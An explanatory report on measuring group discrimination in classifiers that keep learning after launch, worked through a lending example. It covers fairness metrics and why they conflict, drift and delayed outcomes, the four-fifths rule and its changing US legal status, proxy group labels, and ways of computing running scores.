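# Measuring group discrimination in classifiers that are updated online: scores, accuracy and feedback loops

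## Background: classifiers that keep learning and the groups they judge

Banks, hospitals and tax offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who needs closer monitoring after surgery, or what a house is worth. A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". A discrimination score compares how a classifier treats two groups of people, for example by subtracting the share of women who get a loan from the share of men who do. This score is easy to compute for a classifier trained once on a fixed set of records, but many classifiers keep learning after launch. As loans come due, the bank updates the model with the results, and the discrimination score can change.

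In this report, "discrimination" always means a difference in treatment between groups. A measured difference does not by itself prove that anyone acted from prejudice or broke the law. In credit scoring and medical statistics, the word often means a model's ability to tell good risks from bad ones.

### One decision, four outcomes

Most classifiers work in two steps. In lending, for example, the model first uses facts about an applicant, called features, to compute a score between 0 and 1, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. This score describes one person, unlike a discrimination score, which describes two groups. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, so a lender might approve everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reduce the number of loans without changing how the model ranks applicants.

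Approval is the favourable decision. The protected group is the one that might be at a disadvantage, and the comparison group is the one it is compared with.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A (the comparison group) and 200 from group B (the protected group). The base rate, meaning the share of a group that would repay a loan, is 60% in A and 40% in B. Using the model, the lender accepts 80% of the people in each group who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

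So A contains 480 people who would repay, of whom the lender accepts 384, and 320 who would not, of whom it accepts 64. B contains 80 people who would repay, of whom it accepts 64, and 120 who would not, of whom it accepts 24. Each applicant falls into one of four cells, and the table that counts them is a confusion matrix:

| Group | Would repay, accepted (true positive) | Would repay, rejected (false negative) | Would not repay, accepted (false positive) | Would not repay, rejected (true negative) | All accepted |
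|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (800) | 384 | 96 | 64 | 256 | 448 |
| B (200) | 64 | 16 | 24 | 96 | 88 |

The model is right about 640 of the 800 people in A and 160 of the 200 in B, which is 80% in each. Yet the lender accepts 56% of A and only 44% of B. The arithmetic behind this is a formula that Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use to study how such gaps move:

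acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share accepted among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share accepted among people who would not. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 for B. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, and whether it counts as discrimination depends on the measure used.

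The table also includes whether the 464 rejected applicants would have repaid. A real lender cannot know this, because it sees repayment only among the 536 people it accepted.

### Learning from one case after another

In online updating, the model changes after each new labelled case or small batch, and the cycle runs like this:

1. An applicant arrives, and the current model computes a score.
2. The lender compares the score with the threshold and accepts or rejects.
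3. The outcome comes in: the borrower repays or defaults.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the model to that outcome, and the adjusted model scores the next applicant.

What "adjusts" means depends on the algorithm. In logistic regression, a common and simple model, each feature has a weight, and one step of learning is

w ← w + η(y − p)x

where x stands for the applicant's features, w for the weights, p for the estimated probability of repayment, y for the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and η for a small step size. If an applicant with p = 0.7 defaults, y − p is −0.7, and the weights shift so that similar applicants score lower next time. Had she repaid, the term would have been +0.3 and the shift smaller and upward. The step reduces prediction error and does nothing else; no term in it compares the two groups. Of the 536 accepted applicants in the example, 448 belong to A, so A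 also supplies most of the steps.

Because the model scores each case before learning from it, every prediction tests the model on unseen data, and no separate test set is needed. This is called test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi, 2021) describes the standard form, in which the true label of each case arrives before the next case does.

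That assumption rarely holds in lending. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployed credit model can learn only from loans that have matured, months or years after the lender made them. Its benchmark of 19 public credit datasets therefore scores each application on arrival, using a model fitted only to the outcomes known by then. Splitting the records by date is not equivalent, because a loan made just before the cut-off resolves after it, so the training data would include outcomes not yet known when the test period began.

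Late outcomes also affect the choice between updating after every case and updating after every batch. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, list the drawbacks of each. Batch learning requires choosing a batch size, and the model learns nothing from the newest cases until a batch is full. Per-case learners need many examples to learn a pattern correctly, and they have fewer established methods for evaluation and for correcting bias. When outcomes arrive late, both kinds must store each case until its label arrives, which removes much of the storage advantage of per-case learning. The team compared the two on five synthetic streams of a million cases each and on about 6.5 million real bank transfers, some of them fraudulent, all with delayed labels, and found that per-case updating did not perform better than batch updating.

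A classifier can also combine these approaches. *When to Retrain* (2026) treats what a model does between full retrainings as a separate design choice. The model can stay frozen or be updated slightly on each labelled case.

Under batch updating, one model makes all the decisions between two updates, so a discrimination score computed over those decisions describes that model. Under per-case updating, a score over 1,000 decisions may combine decisions from hundreds of slightly different models.

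Classifiers are usually updated because of concept drift, a change over time in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*. Real drift changes the right answer for familiar kinds of cases. For example, after interest rates rise, borrowers may default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income and debts. Virtual drift leaves the old answers valid but brings in cases that were rare or absent in the model's training data, as when a lender opens a branch in a new region. Some researchers use "concept drift" only for real drift. Both kinds can be abrupt or gradual, and old patterns can return, as seasonal ones do.

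### Why a check at launch does not settle the matter

Organisations typically audit such systems once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). It describes a credit model that passes its audit. Six months later, after a retraining, the model has kept its overall accuracy, but the gap in acceptance rates has grown past the limit that would have blocked its launch. Nobody notices because the lender's dashboard tracks only accuracy.

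Suppose an update makes the lender's model better at spotting bad risks in A, so that the lender wrongly accepts 48 of them instead of 64, but worse at recognising good risks in B, so that the lender accepts 48 of them instead of 64. The model then makes 16 fewer errors in A and 16 more in B, and overall accuracy stays at 80%. But the lender now accepts 54% of A and 36% of B, so the gap has grown from 12 percentage points to 18.

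Real updates have both widened and narrowed gaps between groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks for all patients together strayed too far from observed frequencies.

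For readmission, updating returned the accuracy gap between women and men to roughly its original size. For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster among Black patients than among white patients, and updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. Updating the pneumonia model also left a wider gap between women and men in the quality of its risk estimates than not updating would have. Without updates, the estimates stayed about as good for women but got worse for men, which narrowed the gap. Updating mostly improved the estimates for men. Davis and colleagues suspect this is because men made up about 91% of the cases. The study was exploratory and the estimates for women were imprecise, but the results suggest that keeping a model accurate does not necessarily keep it fair.

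The frozen copies matter to that conclusion because the gap might have changed even without the update. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) base their audits on the same comparison, running the updated and original models on the same fresh, labelled cases. They also warn that a gap can shrink because one group's results got worse, so an auditor has to check each group's rates as well as the gap.

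Gaps between groups can change even when a model is not updated. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) documents this in property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The assessor's office sets a value for each home and normally keeps it for three years, until the next reassessment. In the southern suburbs in 2017, cheap homes were assessed too high relative to their prices. A home that sold for 1% more had a ratio of assessed value to price about 0.46% lower. Over the next five years, prices there nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. By the end of the assessment cycle, the 0.46% figure had fallen to 0.38%, although no assessed value had changed. The assessments come from a valuation model, but the same thing happens to a fixed classifier when base rates change.

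If B's base rate rises from 40% to 50%, say because a large employer opens nearby, then 100 people in B would repay and 100 would not. With the same model, the lender accepts 80 of those who would repay and 20 of those who would not. That is 50% of B, so the gap in acceptance rates between A and B halves from 12 points to 6. Asiaee and Aryan prove that in such a case the true and false positive rates do not change, while acceptance rates generally do. The proof assumes that within each group, the people who would repay still look as they did before, as do those who would not. A downturn that pushes previously safe borrowers into default could violate this assumption.

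Decisions can also affect later training data. A lender that rejects most applicants from group B collects few repayment records from that group, so its next model has few to learn from.

Legal duties are only loosely tied to these changes. As Liu notes, New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms, regardless of what has changed since the last one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting performance data after launch. However, it requires a new conformity assessment only when the system is substantially modified, and it does not specify what in the data should trigger a review.

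### The first studies on data streams

Computer scientists had studied discrimination in fixed datasets since at least 2008. Research on data streams, where new cases keep arriving, dealt with drift and speed and judged models by predictive performance. Two 2019 papers, both co-written by Eirini Ntoutsi of Leibniz University Hannover, combined these lines of work. Each team believed its paper was the first of its kind. Both teams call the protected group "deprived" and the comparison group "favored".

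In *FAHT*, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019) updated a decision tree one case at a time. One of their datasets was Adult, about 48,800 census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, the share of men earning above that amount is 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. In the predictions of an ordinary streaming tree, trained only for accuracy, the gap was 22.59 points. Drift is an unlikely cause, since the researchers had shuffled the records. On a larger census dataset, the gap was slightly smaller in the same kind of tree's predictions (6.84 points) than in the data (7.63 points). Training for accuracy alone can therefore widen or narrow the gap between groups.

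Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019), in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, were concerned that a model may become less fair as it shifts its decision boundary to follow drift. They worked with batches of 1,000 records and computed the gap between groups in each incoming batch. If the gap exceeded a set limit, they altered the batch before the model learned from it.

Two years later, Iosifidis and colleagues argued against judging each batch by itself, because gaps too small to matter in any one batch can add up. They cited research showing that the pay gap between Black and white college graduates was small at hiring and grew over the years. They proposed counting decisions from the beginning of the stream instead.

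## Choosing a discrimination measure

Researchers have proposed more than twenty measures for judging a gap such as the lender's 12 points, according to a survey cited by Iosifidis and colleagues. The common ones differ mainly in whom they count: all applicants, only the good risks (people who would repay), only the bad risks (people who would not), or only the people the lender accepted.

### Formulas, and their values for the lender

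In the formulas below, P(accepted | A) is the share of group A that the lender accepts, and P(accepted | A, would repay) is the share it accepts among members of A who would repay.

- Statistical parity gap = P(accepted | A) − P(accepted | B)
- Acceptance ratio = P(accepted | B) ÷ P(accepted | A), where 1 means parity
- Equal opportunity gap = P(accepted | A, would repay) − P(accepted | B, would repay)
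- Predictive equality gap = P(accepted | A, would not repay) − P(accepted | B, would not repay)
- Accuracy gap = P(correct decision | A) − P(correct decision | B)
- Predictive parity gap = P(would repay | A, accepted) − P(would repay | B, accepted)

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate, and the predictive equality gap is the difference in false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be 0. The predictive parity gap is the difference in precision, the share of accepted applicants who repay.

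Calibration concerns the model's score for each person, before a threshold turns it into a decision. A model is calibrated within groups if, in both A and B, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score.

The table gives each measure for the lender's original decisions. The last column gives the same measures after the update described earlier, which made the model better at identifying bad risks in A and worse at identifying good risks in B.

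| Measure | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap or ratio | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity gap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0.857 | 0.727 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

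The original decisions satisfy equalized odds and equal accuracy, and fail statistical parity and predictive parity.

Iosifidis and colleagues define predictive equality with true negative rates, the share of bad risks that the lender rejects. A true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate, so the gap changes sign, and the −0.05 in the table becomes +0.05. A positive statistical parity score in their work means that the protected group is worse off, but a positive predictive equality score means that bad risks in the protected group get loans more easily.

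Differences and ratios can also give different impressions. Acceptance rates of 5% for group A and 4% for group B differ by only one point, but their ratio is 0.8. Rates of 98% and 90% differ by eight points, yet their ratio is 0.92, which is closer to equality even though the lender rejects people from B five times as often as people from A.

"Equal error rates" is ambiguous, because some authors use it to mean equalized odds and others use it to mean equal accuracy, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose all 160 of the lender's errors in A were loans to bad risks, and all 40 of its errors in B were rejections of good risks. Accuracy would still be 80% in each group, but the lender would accept every good risk in A and only half of those in B.

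### Why the measures conflict

Write b for a group's base rate, t for its true positive rate and f for its false positive rate. The earlier formula for acceptance rates then becomes

acceptance rate = f + b(t − f)

If t and f are the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires, subtracting B's rate from A's gives

statistical parity gap = (difference in base rates) × (t − f)

The lender's statistical parity gap is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The gap can be 0 only if the base rates match or the lender accepts good and bad risks at the same rate (t = f). A perfect model would have a gap of 0.20, the full difference in base rates, so improving the model equally for both groups widens the gap.

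Precision conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. Among accepted applicants, the ratio of good risks to bad risks is bt to (1 − b)f, so

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [t ÷ f]

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, so t ÷ f is also the same. The ratio of good loans to bad ones among approvals is [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [t ÷ f], where b is the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, precision must differ too. For the lender, t ÷ f is 4. In group A the ratio is 1.5 × 4 = 6, or six good loans for every bad one, so precision is 6/7, or 0.857. In group B the ratio is 0.667 × 4 = 2.67, so precision is 0.727. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) derived an equivalent formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*.

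The proof has three exceptions. The first is equal base rates. The second is a false positive rate of 0, because a lender that never accepts a bad risk has a precision of 100% in both groups, even if it rejects many good risks. The third is a useless model that accepts only bad risks and so has a precision of 0 in both groups. If the share of good risks among rejected applicants must also match, the only models left when base rates differ are those that are always right or always wrong.

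Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a model is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of the good risks and x the average score of the bad risks. Then b = by + (1 − b)x, or

x(1 − b) = b(1 − y)

Suppose x and y are the same in both groups while b differs. The equation can then hold for both values of b only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. They also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

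How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 50% and 48% and the lender's error rates, precision would be 0.80 in one group and 0.79 in the other, a difference few people would dispute. With base rates of 60% and 40%, closing the gap in precision would harm B. The lender could raise B's threshold until it accepted 48 of the 80 good risks and 8 of the 120 bad ones. Precision in B would then be 48/56, or 0.857, the same as in A. But the lender would accept only 28% of B, the statistical parity gap would grow from 12 points to 28, and there would be an equal opportunity gap of 20 points.

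A well-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated higher risk did reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. Recorded reoffending was about 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the white defendants, so a tool with similar precision in both groups and an ordinary rate of error had to have unequal error rates.

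### The case for and against each measure

Since no classifier can satisfy every measure when base rates differ, the choice rests on a view of what the groups are owed.

Statistical parity suits people who think that groups do not differ in any way that should matter, or that the differences come from past injustice that a lender should not pass on. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, call the assumption behind this view "we're all equal" and contrast it with "what you see is what you get", the assumption that the recorded data reflect real differences. Statistical parity and its ratio form are also the only measures here that do not depend on recorded outcomes, which may reflect past discrimination. Amarasinghe, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation for Fairness-Aware Self Adjusting Memory Classifiers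 in Data Streams*, chose statistical parity because it is simple to implement and popular.

The main objection is that statistical parity places no limit on whom the lender accepts within a group. To match A's 56%, the lender would have to accept 112 people from B. Only 80 people in B would repay, so at least 32 of the loans would go bad. The lender could also choose the 112 by lottery while selecting carefully in A, and the score would still be 0. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues warned in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that an organisation could deliberately choose poor candidates from a group so that their later failures seem to justify discrimination against it. A lender can also get a score near 0 by rejecting nearly everyone.

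Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The moral idea behind equal opportunity is that people who would repay a loan have an equally strong claim to one in both groups. The measure does not cover people who would not repay. If a lender accepted 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group, but also accepted everyone in group B who would not repay and no such applicants in group A, the gap would be 0 even though all the defaults would be in group B.

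Predictive equality compares false positive rates across groups. It matters most where a false positive seriously harms the person being classified. In bail decisions, for example, "positive" means high risk, and a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. Equalized odds suits cases where false positives and false negatives both hurt people.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to all of these error-rate measures in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so the rates can differ between groups even when the lender applies one sensible standard to everybody. For example, two groups of 100 people might each have a base rate of 50%. In the first group, half the people score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In the second, half score 0.6 and half score 0.4. All the scores are calibrated, and the lender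 accepts everyone above 0.5. It accepts 50 people from each group, so statistical parity holds. But it accepts 45 of the 50 good risks in the first group and only 30 of the 50 in the second, which is an equal opportunity gap of 30 percentage points.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would leave the threshold alone, because closing the gap means holding people with the same risk to different standards. Hardt and colleagues see such a gap as a reason to use the measure. The lender knows less about the second group, and applicants in that group who would repay bear the consequences. Requiring equal error rates shifts the cost to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better information. The disagreement depends on whether the lender could realistically learn more. If it could, the gap reflects a failure the lender can fix; otherwise, equal error rates require either different thresholds or worse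 decisions for the first group.

Predictive parity and calibration rest on the idea that a decision or a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of repayment in A and 50% in B, a loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently. Brian Hedden (2021) defends calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. He argues that someone who predicts each toss from the mark treats everyone fairly, yet if the mix of coins differs between the rooms, the predictions can violate every statistical criterion of fairness he examines except calibration within groups.

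Calibration may be necessary for fairness, but it is not sufficient. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. A lender could ignore everything it knew about individuals and give every member of A a score of 0.6 and every member of B a score of 0.4. These scores would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender would accept all of A and nobody from B. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with redlining, where a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores while it shuts out creditworthy people.

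A gap in precision is also hard to interpret. Economists use it in the outcome test, which assumes that if a lender held B to a stricter standard, the people it accepted from B would repay more often than those it accepted from A. In the example, the lender treats good risks the same in both groups, and bad risks too. The people it accepts from B still repay less often, 73% against 86%, because the base rates differ, so the test might wrongly suggest that the lender favours B. The same problem arises in the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. A calibrated model's precision is the average score of the people accepted, so it is 90% in one group and 60% in the other, although the threshold is the same.

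### What each measure needs in operation

A lender can compute the statistical parity gap and the acceptance ratio as soon as it makes its decisions, because both require only the decisions and each applicant's group. It can compute every other measure only after it observes outcomes.

The measures also differ in whose outcomes they require. Precision requires outcomes only for accepted applicants, so the lender can compute it once the loans mature. The lender can also check calibration for these applicants, but only at scores above the threshold. The equal opportunity gap, the predictive equality gap and the accuracy gap also require outcomes for rejected applicants, which lenders normally don't have.

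Computing such measures from accepted applicants alone gives a misleading result. The lender sees repayments only from people it accepted, so the true positive rate appears to be 100% in both groups and the equal opportunity gap appears to be 0, however unfair the rejections were.

### The four-fifths rule

None of the formulas specifies how large a gap is too large. The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 1978).

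The guidelines apply to employment, not to loans, but the lender's figures show how the rule works. The acceptance ratio is 0.44 ÷ 0.56 = 0.786, just under the limit. Accepting two more applicants from B would raise it to 0.804. The update in the table lowers it to 0.67. The rise in B's base rate described earlier would raise it to 0.89, so the decisions would pass even if the model did not change.

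The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions have discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. An employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. When numbers are that small, the agencies may look at a longer period or the results of the same procedure elsewhere. For a model that keeps learning, a longer period has the drawback of mixing decisions from several versions.

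Under the guidelines, an employer may keep using a procedure that has adverse impact if it has validated the procedure, for example with data showing that test scores predict job performance. The agencies usually look first at selection rates for the whole hiring process, and if those pass, they normally leave the separate steps alone. A résumé-scoring model with a low ratio might therefore escape attention if later interviews raised the overall ratio enough to pass.

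### The rule's legal standing after 2025 and 2026

The guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII through a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and 1991 amendments to the statute set out how to prove it. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

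Title VII contains no four-fifths threshold. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) notes that the agency can issue binding regulations under it only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The threshold has therefore always been guidance on how agencies would enforce the law. In May 2023 the agency extended its advice to automated hiring with *Title VII and AI* (2023), which discussed how existing requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI.

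Federal policy then reversed. An April 2025 executive order set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC later decided to stop disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, a separate law that covers recipients of federal money, arguing that the law prohibits only intentional discrimination.

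On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the employment guidelines unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), acknowledges that they were "still in effect". Its main objection is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race. The opinion cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to choose between using a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and throwing out the results. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city's race-based decision to throw them out was unlawful, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them.

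The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Statistics could still be one piece of evidence of intent. An employer would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. In its announcement, the Justice Department listed aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the practices employers could use.

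Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal question about any screening device is simply whether it measures what the job requires. She writes that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain, and that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone responsible. Her argument fits the statute's order of proof, in which unequal acceptance rates only start the inquiry and evidence about the job can end it. The Office of Legal Counsel is concerned with what employers do beforehand to avoid an inquiry. Both can be right about the same ratio, since a test that triggers costly scrutiny also gives employers a reason to manage their acceptance rates.

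The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring points out, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. But agencies have begun to act on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations but still requires selection methods to be job-related. The change took effect on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

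National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to go further and rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. It would deal with the recordkeeping rules separately. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC said its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. In mid-June 2026, the Labor Department's parallel copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

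Rescission would remove the EEOC's four-fifths threshold and its instructions for validating a test, but not repeal Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, according to National Law Review, and courts might still treat the old validation principles as persuasive. Some states and cities are also adding bias audits for automated hiring tools. An employer that stops calculating the ratio because federal agencies have lost interest in it could still need the figures in court.

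### Matching the measure to the purpose

An organisation should choose its measures before it sees the results, because when base rates differ between groups it can usually find a measure that its model passes. The lender could reasonably use the statistical parity gap, which it can calculate at once, and precision in each group, which it can calculate as loans mature. The equal opportunity gap may be closer to what the lender cares about, but to calculate it the lender would first need a way to learn what happens to people it rejects.

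| Purpose | Outcomes needed | Trust needed in the recorded outcomes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track who gets loans from the first day | None | None | Statistical parity gap |
| Screen a US hiring procedure for adverse impact | None | None for the ratio; validation needs reliable performance data | Acceptance ratio, with a significance test |
| Give good risks the same chance in both groups | Accepted and rejected applicants | High | Equal opportunity gap |
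| Limit wrongful acceptances where they do the most harm | Accepted and rejected applicants | High | Predictive equality gap |
| Limit both kinds of error | Accepted and rejected applicants | High | Equalized odds |
| Check that accepted applicants repay equally often | Accepted applicants | High | Predictive parity gap |
| Check scores before setting or moving a threshold | Applicants across the range of scores in use | High | Calibration within groups |

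## Computing the score as decisions arrive

The tables so far cover 1,000 applicants counted all at once. When the lender updates a score as each applicant arrives, the score also depends on which decisions the lender counts, how much weight it gives old ones, and how it handles missing outcomes.

### What to log

The lender can compute or recompute every score in this section if it keeps one row per application with:

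- the time of the decision
- the version of the model that made it
- the model's estimated probability of repayment, the threshold and the decision
- the applicant's group, or the estimate used in its place
- the outcome and the date it became known, with separate codes for "not known yet" and "will never be known"

When the model updates after each case, almost every decision has its own model version, so the lender can save a copy at intervals and log the number of the latest copy. The two codes for missing outcomes distinguish loans that have not matured from rejected applications. If software treats either code as a loan default, the error rates will be wrong.

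The lender can compute a running score from a few counters, but it still needs the log of individual decisions because it cannot correct the counters without it if it discovers that it assigned people to the wrong groups.

### When the lender does not know applicants' groups

Lenders often have no record of applicants' race or ethnicity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey, describes the usual substitute, a proxy model that infers the missing attribute from correlated features such as surname and address. An inaccurate proxy can make the gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is.

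Suppose a proxy correctly labels 90% of A and 80% of B. Of the lender's 1,000 applicants, it labels 760 as A (720 correctly) and 240 as B (160 correctly). If its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the acceptance rates are 55.4% for people labelled A and 48% for people labelled B. The measured gap is 7.4 points, and the true gap is 12. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (share of A among those labelled A − share of A among those labelled B)

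Here the factor is 0.947 − 0.333 = 0.614.

A proxy can also widen the measured gap. Suppose half of B lives in neighbourhoods where the lender accepts 30% of applicants from B, and the other half lives elsewhere, where it accepts 58%. A proxy based on address labels only the first half as B and everyone else as A. The measured gap then grows to 26 points, because the proxy and the lending model both depend on the neighbourhood. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that audits that use inferred race in a regression can likewise hide real disparities or produce spurious ones.

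An auditor can use the proxy's probabilities directly instead of assigning each person to a group. One way is to fit a line that predicts acceptance from the probability of belonging to B. The slope, with its sign reversed, estimates the gap if the probabilities are calibrated and the features behind them affect acceptance only through group membership. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) used only such probabilities to audit 30,162 records from the Adult dataset. For the group contrast that the proxy identified best, the audit estimated an income disparity of 0.034 (standard error 0.017), compared with 0.028 from the recorded groups. According to the paper, neither condition is guaranteed, and address would often violate the second.

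Averaging the probabilities has its own bias. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) shows that if an imperfect estimator is right on average for the whole population, it understates the protected group's share wherever that group is concentrated.

A score tracked over time can also change because the applicant population changes, even if the lender treats both groups as before. If B grows from 20% to 40% of applicants and nothing else changes, the factor in the formula rises from 0.614 to 0.713, and the measured gap rises from 7.4 points to 8.6. The lender can check for this by regularly asking a random sample of applicants for their group and recomputing the factor. It should also log the proxy's version, since a new proxy can change the score suddenly.

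### Four ways to keep the score

Let N<sub>A</sub> and N<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of applicants from each group, and P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> the numbers accepted. The statistical parity gap is

score = P<sub>A</sub> ÷ N<sub>A</sub> − P<sub>B</sub> ÷ N<sub>B</sub>

To compute the equal opportunity gap, the lender keeps the same four counters but counts only people who would repay. The methods below differ in how long a decision stays in the counters.

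A cumulative score counts everything since the start. Iosifidis and colleagues add a small constant l to each denominator, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero until both groups had appeared:

score = P<sub>A</sub> ÷ (N<sub>A</sub> + l) − P<sub>B</sub> ÷ (N<sub>B</sub> + l)

The constant lowers both rates, and lowers the smaller group's rate more. With l = 1, a lender that had accepted 40 of 80 people from A and 10 of 20 from B would get a score of 0.018 instead of 0. The effect shrinks as the counts grow, and can be avoided by reporting no score until each group has a reasonable number of applicants.

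Cumulative scores respond more slowly as decisions accumulate. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the t-th case can change a running average by at most 1/t. After 1,000 decisions about a group, the next one can change the group's acceptance rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

A batch score resets after each month or each fixed number of decisions. Batches are easy to match to model versions and reporting periods, but equal rates within every batch do not guarantee equal rates overall. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case, shown here with batches of 100. In the first month, 1 person from A and 99 from B apply, and the lender rejects everyone. In the second, 99 from A and 1 from B apply, and the lender accepts everyone. The gap in acceptance rates is 0 in each month but 98 points over the two months.

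The same paper proves that a limit on the gap that holds in every batch also holds for the total if each batch contains equal numbers of people from both groups, or if both groups' acceptance rates stay within the same narrow band in every batch. Both results are reasons to publish the two rates and the group sizes along with the gap.

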